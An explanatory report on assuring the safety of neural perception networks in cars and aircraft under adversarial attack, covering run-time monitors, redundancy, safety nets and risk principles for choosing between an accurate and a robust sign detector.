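A manufacturer could combine its safety and security analyses. The safety team would work out what happens if the car misses an altered sign, and the security team would rate how hard it is to make one that works. If the outcome is severe and the attack is easy, the manufacturer would have to protect the car, and it would not need to estimate the number of attackers first. EASA's method for aircraft already combines severity and difficulty this way, so most of the procedure exists. The combined analysis would still produce a risk rating rather than a rate, and neither EASA nor UNECE provides a way to convert a lower risk rating for attacks into a number of additional missed signs in ordinary traffic.

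## Monitors and redundancy around a fallible network

A manufacturer that cannot guarantee how a perception network behaves in the worst case may still be able to guarantee how the whole vehicle behaves. To do this, it adds a run-time monitor simple enough to understand fully, and a fallback that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The network may then make occasional errors, as long as the monitor catches the dangerous ones and the fallback is safe. Attackers make it much harder for the monitor to catch dangerous errors.

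### A network and a trusted check

The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced this principle for control software under the name Simplex. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply it to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. Their design repeats four steps:

1. A neural network reads the camera and lidar and proposes steering, throttle and braking.
2. A separate program groups the lidar points into obstacles using geometry alone, with no trained parts.
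3. The program compares its obstacles with those the network has reported.
4. If the network has missed an obstacle in a critical position, the program overrides it and brakes.

The program always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least k·x + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. This detection range sets a safe top speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the program always detects an obstacle 60 centimetres high within 40 metres. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 64 km/h, ignoring reaction time.

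Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs per case.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | every run | 100% |
| Network with the check | none | 10% |
| Check that also uses the network's lane markings | none | 70% |

The check prevented every collision but often stopped the car for an obstacle it could have driven past. In the improved version, the program uses the lane boundaries that the network reports and eases off the throttle instead of stopping for an obstacle in the next lane. In a separate experiment, the program gave a planner the missed obstacle's location, and the planner steered around it and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

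The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away. The improved version also needs correct lane markings. Bansal and colleagues treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither output feeds into the other, but the same network produces both from the same images. They find that if both are wrong at once, the improved version is more likely to fail than the simple one. They consider this case outside the guarantee, which is reasonable for accidental errors, but an adversarial input could cause it far more often than chance would.

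The program also checks only whether an obstacle exists. It would not detect that the network had misclassified a stop sign as a speed limit sign, because the sign is not in the car's way.

### Checking a runway against its known shape

The landing system that Valentin, Katz and colleagues built with support from Airbus has no second detector. As described earlier, its network predicts the four runway corners with a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and its monitor checks them against the runway's known shape. Up to a constant, the training loss for one coordinate is

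error²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

A large σ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error.

The predictions are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as the network's σ predicts. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve, about 68% of true positions should lie within one σ of the prediction and 95% within two. The researchers compared the predicted and observed shares across the range of probabilities. They also measured sharpness, which is how small σ is, because a network that gave the same large σ for every image could be calibrated but useless.

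On 1,261 validation images, the network they used for the monitor had a mean error of 0.80 pixels and a typical σ of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest raising each σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They split the images at random, so pictures of the same runway may appear in both the training and validation sets, which would make the results look better than they should.

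The monitor checks whether the projected corners match the predicted ones. It divides each discrepancy by its σ, squares the results, and adds them to get a total s, with a correction because the pose was fitted to the same corners. It rejects the output if s is above a threshold T.

The four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, a monitor with threshold T rejects a fraction e^(−T/2) of good outputs. A threshold of 7.8 rejects 2% of them, while a threshold of 12.4 rejects 0.2% but lets more bad outputs through.

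In one common failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers added an error of the same size to all the validation images, and the resulting values of s were clearly separate from the ordinary ones.

Small errors in the four corners can combine in eight independent ways, and six of these look exactly like a change in the aircraft's pose, so the monitor cannot detect them. If all four corners move as they would for an aircraft further to the left, s stays small and the monitor accepts the wrong position. Valentin, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot work when all the errors are perfectly correlated. An attacker could produce such errors deliberately, even though they may be rare by chance.

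EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the network's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues monitor the internal representation of a similar landing network. They break its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns and separate those that follow the runway's structure from those that follow image style, such as haze or colour. The monitor rejects an image if the network has found too few of the relevant patterns. In an artificial test it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a monitor might catch cases where the network's predicted runway corners are consistent with one another but based on the wrong features.

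### A monitor that catches 99% of errors

Suppose a landing network produces a million outputs, of which 1% are bad. A monitor catches 99% of the bad outputs and rejects 2% of the good ones. The right-hand column adds an attacker who makes one output in a thousand bad in a way the monitor never catches.

| | No monitor | Monitor | Monitor, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs used | 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
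| Good outputs rejected | 0 | 19,800 | 19,780 |
| Outputs used in total | 1,000,000 | 970,300 | 970,330 |
| Availability | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Without attacks, undetected errors fall from one output in 100 to one in 10,000, but availability falls by three percentage points. Two-thirds of the rejected outputs were good. The whole system therefore faces the same trade-off between average performance and protection against the worst errors, except that it loses service instead of accuracy. As with satellite guidance, the pilot or autopilot at least receives an alert when the function is unavailable.

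Even this monitor falls far short of aviation's requirements. ICAO allows one undetected dangerous error in five million approaches. If each approach depended on a single output, and every bad output were dangerous, the monitored network's error rate would be 500 times that limit. Availability may also be worse than it looks. A rejected image does little harm if a good one follows a tenth of a second later, but if rejections come in long runs, the aircraft could lose guidance on about one approach in 34. EGNOS, the European satellite service, commits to at most one interruption in 200 approaches across most of Europe.

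With attacks, undetected errors rise elevenfold while availability stays the same, so the operator would see nothing unusual. The 99% catch rate was an average over bad outputs that were not chosen to evade the monitor. An attacker can favour errors that the monitor does not recognise, and the catch rate for those may be zero. A high average catch rate is therefore weak evidence of protection against attacks, just as high nominal accuracy is weak evidence of robust accuracy. To guarantee a minimum catch rate under attack, engineers would need a proof that covers the network and the monitor together, or a check that uses information the attacker cannot influence.

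Measured results are much worse than in the example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three monitors on a runway detector, using 2,212 simulated images. One checked that the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone, another compared brightness and other image statistics with the training data, and the third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of images, by a strict standard for placing the bounding box. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Of the outputs they accepted, 17.7% were still wrong, only slightly less than the 20.2% without monitoring.

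The study also added heavy random noise to the images. The monitor of internal values then caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disturbed the monitor as well as the network. The monitor of image statistics caught all the errors, but only by rejecting every image. A faint adversarial perturbation would barely change those statistics, so neither monitor would reliably catch it.

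Better networks make false alarms harder to justify. If only one output in 10,000 is bad, the same monitor catches 99 errors in a million outputs and rejects almost 20,000 good outputs. *RESCUE* (2026) found a similar problem in robots with learned controllers. With the robots' normal controllers, no monitor gave better overall results than never intervening, although the monitors mostly passed the usual tests of detection and timing. One monitor did improve the overall results in some tests of deliberately weakened controllers, which failed more often.

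### Safety nets

A safety net removes a network's errors by storing the right answer for every input on which the network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two safety nets for simplified versions of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose networks were used in earlier verification work. The original system looks up its advice in tables that are too large for current aircraft computers. Small networks can reproduce most of the advice in far less memory, but their errors could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

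The researchers ran the networks on every entry in the simplified tables and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct answer in a smaller table. In operation, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| System | Advice | Entries checked | Network correct | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | turn left or right | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
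| VCAS | climb or descend | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

A table-only version of the full system would need at least 4 GiB. Christensen and colleagues argue that the approach meets several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including those on generalisation and verification against requirements, because engineers have checked every permitted input. The network's accuracy affects only the amount of memory needed, since a large enough table of corrections would make even a poor network safe. Engineers could therefore give up accuracy for some other merit, as long as the table still fits in the aircraft's memory.

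This works only if there are few enough inputs to check them all and engineers know the right answer for each. The guarantee also applies only to the points on the grid. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest point, and there is no proof that the advice is right between points. The test cases were also small. HCAS fixes both aircraft at one speed, and its table has 53,792 points for each network, while the full version would have about 1.2 billion.

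A camera network meets neither condition. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 362,500 digits, and no table lists the true runway position for each image. A safety net for collision avoidance also doesn't protect against deception earlier in the chain. If the system receives a false position for the other aircraft, its advice will be correct for that position but may be wrong for the real one.

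### Correcting an estimate instead of rejecting it

A monitor usually accepts or rejects an output, but a system can also act on a more cautious version of it. Miao and colleagues did this in the simulated cruise-control tests mentioned earlier. They collected about 5,000 pairs of a true state and the network's estimate from three hours of driving in varied weather, and used them to train a second network that takes an estimate and predicts a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set. If the perception network estimates a gap of 20 metres, and the true gap has ranged from 14 to 23 metres when it gave that estimate, the car behaves as though the gap were 14 metres.

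In the 33 scenarios that the correction made safe, the drives took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, whereas the check by Bansal and colleagues left most routes unfinished when an obstacle stood in the next lane. But the correction also gives weaker protection. On new data, its learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The errors came from rain, fog and darkness. An attack could pair a true state with an estimate that never occurred with it in the training data, and the correction would then start from the wrong set.

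### Splitting an assurance level

Redundancy can also reduce the rigour that each part of a system needs. In aviation, the industry guideline ARP4754A allows this when a failure condition can arise only if two independent functions both fail. For a catastrophic condition, both functions can be at level B, or one at A and the other at C. For a hazardous condition, both can be at level C, or one at B and the other at D, so a conventional function at level B could be paired with a network at level D. If EASA agreed that the two were independent, this might bring the detection of other aircraft within the levels it will initially consider for machine learning.

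ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars, which lets two independent channels at safety integrity level B replace one at level D. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) explains why this did not help with BMW's first level 3 automated driving system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The standard allows the lower integrity levels only if each channel meets the safety requirement alone. A perception channel always misses some obstacles, so each channel has to keep the original level.

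Redundancy still reduces the amount of testing. In a simplified example from the BMW work, a car brakes if at least two of its three channels (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the channels miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

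p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Black-box testing of the whole car would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same figure. The vote also keeps a single false detection from stopping the car.

### When one object deceives several channels

The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If something hides the pedestrian from two channels at once in one encounter in 10,000, the chance of failure rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the earlier figure. The 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case, so the tests would probably still support the lower figure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore allows redundant channels to be tested separately only after an analysis shows that they share no failure modes.

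A second camera with a copy of the same network adds almost no protection against a deceptive object. A different network helps, but it is unclear how much. Published sticker attacks often carried over to unfamiliar research networks but rarely to production cars, so a maker cannot assume either that two different networks will fail together or that they won't.

Different kinds of sensor provide better redundancy, and BMW also trained its channels on separately collected data. But Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light affecting the camera and lidar together made safety violations considerably more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that calibration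 errors can shift the combined picture while each sensor still appears to work normally.

The number of sensors can also be a misleading measure of redundancy, because they don't all provide the same information. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failures it covers. A car with cameras, lidar and radar may have three ways to detect a lorry but only one to read a speed limit, since radar cannot detect paint. A stored map could be a more independent check on signs than another sensor, because a sticker on a sign does not change the map, although roadworks can make it out of date.

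### Stopping a car and breaking off a landing

A car's simplest fallback is to stop. Automated cars can also slow down in heavy rain, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a reasonably safe state without the driver's help. BMW's system switches to a separately computed safe path if at least two of its sensor channels indicate danger. All of these options carry some risk, but a car can brake without an exact position estimate.

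A monitor's value depends partly on the fallback it triggers. In the robot experiments, an immediate stop and reset added 3 to 13 times as much to the cost as a scripted recovery. A car that slows gently or changes lanes after an alarm can therefore tolerate more false alarms than one that always makes an emergency stop.

An aircraft on approach has fewer options and little time. At 70 metres per second on a three-degree descent, it reaches the ground about 16 seconds after passing a height of 60 metres. ICAO's limit for raising an alarm about satellite guidance on a Category I approach is six seconds. If the monitor takes that long, the aircraft flies another 420 metres and loses 22 metres of height before the alarm. A pilot can still climb away and try again, but this uses fuel and requires another way to avoid terrain. After touchdown, there may soon be too little runway left to take off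 again.

The fallback on an aircraft has to be a second source of guidance, such as radio beams, satellite navigation or the pilot's view of the runway. Fog could block both the pilot's view and the camera's, so those two are not independent. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to take over, so it would need another system that could complete the landing or climb away safely.

Attackers can also exploit the fallback. Someone who cannot get a false position past the monitor may still be able to trigger alarms, making cars stop at a busy junction or forcing successive aircraft to abandon their approaches and try again. The safety case therefore has to cover repeated use of the fallback, and the ordinary false-alarm rate does not predict how often an attacker would trigger it.

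## When a less accurate detector is the safer choice

Safety engineers count the extra errors a robust network makes on ordinary signs, and security engineers use a different scale to rate the attacks it withstands. A short calculation can put both on one scale, but it requires a figure for how many signs attackers have altered.

### The break-even share of attacked signs

Take two sign detectors with invented figures. Detector A misses 1% of ordinary signs and 90% of attacked ones. Detector B misses 3% and 40%. A miss here means that the car passes the sign without ever registering it. If q is the share of signs on the car's route that an attacker has altered,

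misses with A = 0.01·(1 − q) + 0.90·q
misses with B = 0.03·(1 − q) + 0.40·q.

B misses fewer signs overall when its gain on attacked signs, 0.50·q, is larger than its loss on ordinary ones, 0.02·(1 − q). That requires

q > 0.02/(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.02/0.52 ≈ 3.8%.

About one sign in 26 would have to be altered. At that rate, a car that passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles would encounter nearly eight altered ones, which seems very unlikely on today's roads.

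The threshold falls if missing an attacked sign does more harm than missing an ordinary one. It may, because an attacker can pick a junction with fast cross traffic, while ordinary misses also happen at quiet junctions. If missing an attacked sign does k times as much harm on average, detector B does less harm overall when q is above 0.02/(0.02 + 0.50·k).

| Harm of an attacked miss compared with an ordinary one | Share of attacked signs above which B does less harm |
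|---|---|
| the same | 3.8%, or one in 26 |
| 10 times | 0.4%, or one in 250 |
| 100 times | 0.04%, or one in 2,500 |
| 1,000 times | 0.004%, or one in 25,000 |

On an aircraft, k could be very large. If a landing network fails to find the runway in ordinary haze, the pilot may only have to climb away and try again, but an attack that makes the network output the wrong position for the runway could cause a crash.

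The rest of the car's software can move the threshold much further. Suppose the ordinary miss rates are per frame, and the car overlooks a sign only if the detector misses it in five frames in a row. If these misses are independent, the car overlooks one ordinary sign in 10 billion with A (0.01⁵) and one in 41 million with B (0.03⁵). A sticker that works throughout the approach would still hide 90% of attacked signs from A and 40% from B. If every overlooked sign does equal harm, B is the safer choice when at least one sign in 21 million carries such a sticker.

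Ordinary errors are never fully independent, so the threshold for these two detectors lies between one in 26 and one in 21 million. Engineers can narrow this range without knowing anything about attackers by measuring how often each network misses an ordinary sign throughout the approach.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a chart that makes the same comparison for three real image classifiers. The most robust classifier makes fewer errors than the undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the kind of attack assumed in the test. The third classifier falls between the other two in accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs, but it is not the best choice at any attack rate. A compromise between A and B that missed 2.5% of ordinary signs and 75% of attacked ones would not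 be the best choice at any attack rate either.

### Four decision rules

People who agree on all these figures can still choose different detectors if they apply different rules. The table compares four rules when attackers have altered one sign in 10,000 and one in ten, assuming each miss does equal harm.

| Rule | One in 10,000 altered | One in ten altered |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | A (misses 1.0%, against 3.0% for B) | B (misses 6.7%, against 9.9% for A) |
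| Fixed minimum: at most 2% of ordinary signs missed | A | A |
| Best worst case | B | B |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Possibly both together | Possibly both together |

The outcome of applying the fixed minimum depends entirely on the limit chosen. At 5%, both detectors would pass, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between them.

The best-worst-case rule compares only the figures for attacked signs, 90% and 40%, however rare attacks are. Taken literally, it would rank a detector that missed 39% of all signs, attacked or not, above detector B.

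The fourth rule, usually shortened to ALARP, comes from British safety practice. It requires a company to keep reducing risk until the burden of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The company therefore has to consider options beyond using A or B alone, such as running both networks and treating a sign as present if either detects it. This combination misses a sign only when both networks miss it, so it misses at most 1% of ordinary signs and 40% of attacked ones. If the two networks' errors are independent, it misses only 0.03% and 36%. But the car needs more computing power and will stop for more signs that aren't there, and an attacker who wants to plant a false sign has to fool only one of the networks. A manufacturer that wanted to use A or B alone would have to show that these drawbacks are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

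No transport rule covered so far requires the lowest expected harm, but several set limits on it, such as the EU's indicative death rate for driverless vehicles. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157 define unreasonable risk by comparing the "overall level of risk" with that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. The word "overall" suggests an authority should compare totals, which favours A unless attacks are common or unusually harmful.

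Aviation regulators typically set fixed minimums. The FAA limits the probability of each failure condition, and EASA expects a trained model to meet its performance requirements. The American braking standard also sets fixed minimums. EASA's security method comes closest to the worst-case rule, because it is based on an attack's severity and difficulty rather than its frequency.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says that ALARP is the main criterion in the United Kingdom, while the United States and the EU require the absence of unreasonable risk. Britain's new law on automated vehicles instead uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. In June 2026 the government published draft principles for applying that standard (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles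 for automated vehicles* lists their five themes, which include obeying traffic rules and anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards. If the final principles require a car to match a careful driver on each theme separately, they will work more like a set of minimums than a limit on total harm.

German law is the least consistent. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues found that one paragraph of the German ordinance forbids driverless vehicles from endangering life and limb at all, while another allows the risk typical of local traffic. An annex requires evidence that driverless vehicles are safer than human-driven ones. Read literally, the first paragraph would rule out both A and B, because each misses some signs.

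### European principles of acceptable risk

A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 has to justify the level of risk it accepts. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard lists four principles for this, including ALARP. Each calls for different evidence:

- Under ALARP, the manufacturer assesses whether further measures are feasible.
- Under positive risk balance, it shows that the vehicle causes less harm than human drivers do.
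- Under GAMAB, French for "globally at least as good", it compares the vehicle with existing systems.
- Under minimum endogenous mortality, it compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

An ethics commission of the German transport ministry made positive risk balance prominent. In 2017 it concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. This principle may not help to choose between A and B, because both or neither could be safer than human drivers.

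GAMAB is stricter for a manufacturer that already has A on the road. *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), from STRMTG, the French authority for automated transport systems, explains how to apply a version of the principle called GAME. A new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one that has run for at least two years with good results. A shortfall in one part can be acceptable if the applicant justifies it by a gain in another part or by an operating measure. For example, an operator might make up for B's extra misses by lowering the speed near junctions.

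B's resistance to attack could in principle be such a gain, but STRMTG's guide excludes vandalism and leaves cybersecurity to a separate analysis. A demonstration that followed the guide would therefore count B's extra ordinary misses but give no credit for the altered signs it reads correctly. The guide is not binding, and an applicant may propose another method, but following it creates a presumption of compliance.

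Whichever principle a manufacturer chooses, it also has to decide how finely to divide the risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes total risk as a sum over all scenarios:

risk = sum of (exposure to the scenario × probability of a crash × severity of the crash).

The exposure to altered signs is the unknown share q, so if q is tiny, they add very little to the total risk. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers then break the overall criterion into test targets for each class of scenario. If they make altered signs a separate class, A could fail that class's target even though its total risk is lower than B's.

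### Whether resisting attacks is worth the lost accuracy

Gilmer and colleagues made the best-known argument for keeping detector A. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on any detector. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The researchers therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but classifies unaltered signs less accurately.

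The break-even share is higher if their argument is right. If only one attack in five uses a sticker that B can resist, and the rest hide the sign from both detectors, attackers would have to alter 16.7% of signs before B missed fewer signs overall than the other detector.

Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs can help an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker looks for unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong. To find a stop sign that the car misses, an attacker would have to try about 100 signs with A, but only 33 with B. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence for reading handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks using small changes. It failed completely when they could alter the background freely, and drawing a line across the image typically caused an error within about six attempts.

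The best reply is that people also notice a covered or fallen sign. Drivers report it, and the road authority fixes it. A sticker that leaves the sign easy for people to read may stay up for months and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer. Knocking over signs also doesn't help an attacker who wants cars to see a sign that isn't there, and the tests on production cars suggest that this is the easier attack.

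Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it and gave an alternative view in the same text. Goodfellow argued that the number of inputs a network gets wrong is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many different networks. Goodfellow considered it unrealistic to assume that attackers are either never present or always present, and wanted developers to approximate the network's operating conditions. The chart with the 7.1% threshold illustrates this approach, but it shows only what follows from a given attack rate, which developers would still have to find.

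The case against B is strong if B resists only faint digital changes, which few attackers on a road could make. It is weaker if B resists printed stickers and false signs, because those are cheap to copy once someone has published a working design.

### Deploying whatever lowers average casualties

A second group of researchers would judge a vehicle by how many lives it saves in total. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve as they gain experience. They save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. In all 500 futures, introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in the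 long run.

Kalra and Groves's reasoning applies to the choice between A and B, although they were not studying adversarial inputs. If a network as accurate as A and as robust as B is ten years away, keeping A off the road until then means ten more years of crashes that A would have prevented. Their reasoning also counts against using B in the meantime, unless attacks exceed the break-even share.

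One weakness is that part of the predicted benefit comes from learning on the road. Driving more miles exposes a network to more weather and more junctions, but teaches it little about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Showing that a car is 10% safer is also very hard. Koopman and Widen give the US death rate as about one per 74 million miles. By a rough calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 20 billion miles to show a 10% improvement with 95% confidence. Koopman and Widen also object that this approach may put today's road users at additional risk to benefit future ones.

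Kalra herself suggested deploying cars when they are more than slightly better than average but not yet nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. A widely reported crash at a deliberately altered sign could cause such a backlash even if the cars were saving lives overall. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that this did not influence the research.

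### Harm that an average hides

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects judging these cars by a single average. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automation cuts annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public would not accept this, even with 30,000 lives saved. Koopman and Widen give a similar example in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign.

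Attacks concentrate harm in this way. Suppose a fleet passes signs a million times, and ten of those times it passes the same altered sign at one junction. The fleet misses about 10,009 signs with A and 30,004 with B, so A is much better on average. But for the people who cross at that junction, a car using A is 90 times as likely to miss the sign as it would be elsewhere, while a car using B is about 13 times as likely.

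Putting the same network in every car adds another danger. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a faulty software update or an unfamiliar situation can affect hundreds of automated cars at once. Koopman and Widen warn that this could invalidate forecasts that treat failures as random and independent. A published sticker design that fools the network would have a similar effect. To address a related concern, a proposal in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* introduces a benchmark of "effectively no fleet incidents", on the premise that none of the usual principles, including ALARP and positive risk balance, matches the safety record of mature car systems.

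Koopman instead proposes separate minimums. A vehicle should be no worse than human drivers on average, should not shift substantial risk onto an identifiable group, and should avoid unjustified violations of traffic rules. A large margin on one would not make up for failing another. Under such a scheme, A might fail because of how it performs at altered signs, and B might fail the comparison with human drivers. The manufacturer would then have to improve one of them, or combine them, before selling the car.

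A defender of averages can reply that separate minimums may rule out the option with the fewest deaths. In Koopman's example, refusing the automated cars would mean accepting 40,000 deaths a year instead of 10,000. Almost any change in traffic will leave some group slightly worse off if analysts divide road users finely enough, so someone has to decide which groups count. Koopman accepts that his approach might save somewhat fewer lives at first, and he sets most of his minimums at the level of a competent human driver, not at perfection. His argument is most convincing when the concentrated risk can practicably be removed. If it can't, a regulator has to decide whether an uneven risk is worse than a higher overall one.

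### Estimating the attack rate, or deciding without it

A survey of road signs could quickly settle the simplest version of the comparison. If inspectors checked 77 signs, chosen at random from those that cars pass, and found none altered, they could say with 95% confidence that the share of altered signs was below the break-even figure of 3.8%. If missing an altered sign did 1,000 times as much harm, they would need to check about 75,000 signs. For the threshold of one in 21 million, they would need about 62 million.

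Only a fleet of cars could check that many. To find successful attacks that hide signs, a car with a stored map could save an image whenever the map shows a sign that the network does not report, and a person could then look for stickers. To find false signs, the car could save an image whenever the network reports a sign that the map lacks. Road authorities' records of defaced and stolen signs would also give some idea of how often people tamper with signs, although most vandals are not trying to deceive a car.

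All this evidence describes past attacks, but regulators could still use the break-even share, because they only need to judge whether the future attack rate is likely to be above or below it. They could ask a manufacturer to report both detectors' miss rates and the resulting break-even share, then make that judgement themselves. This would fit a recommendation by Nolte, Brettin and colleagues that regulation should encourage developers to document their reasons for trade-offs.

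If the authority can agree only on the highest attack share it considers credible, it can compare the largest mistake it could make with each choice. Choosing B when there are no attacks causes two additional misses per 100 signs. Choosing A when attackers have altered a share q of signs causes 52q − 2 additional misses per 100 signs, which is more than two if q is above 7.7%, twice the break-even share. To limit its largest mistake, the authority would therefore choose B only if it considered an attack share above 7.7% credible. With a harm ratio of 1,000, that threshold falls to one sign in 12,500.

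A manufacturer could also use A for now and keep B ready. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which defenders can adapt to the attacks they see, from proactive ones, which must anticipate attacks. If the fleet's images showed that altered signs had passed the threshold, the manufacturer could send B to every car as a software update. This would avoid B's extra misses while attacks remain rare, but it would not protect the first victims of a new attack. It would also work less well for aircraft, because the maker would probably need approval for the replacement network, and a single successful attack on a landing could kill everyone on board.
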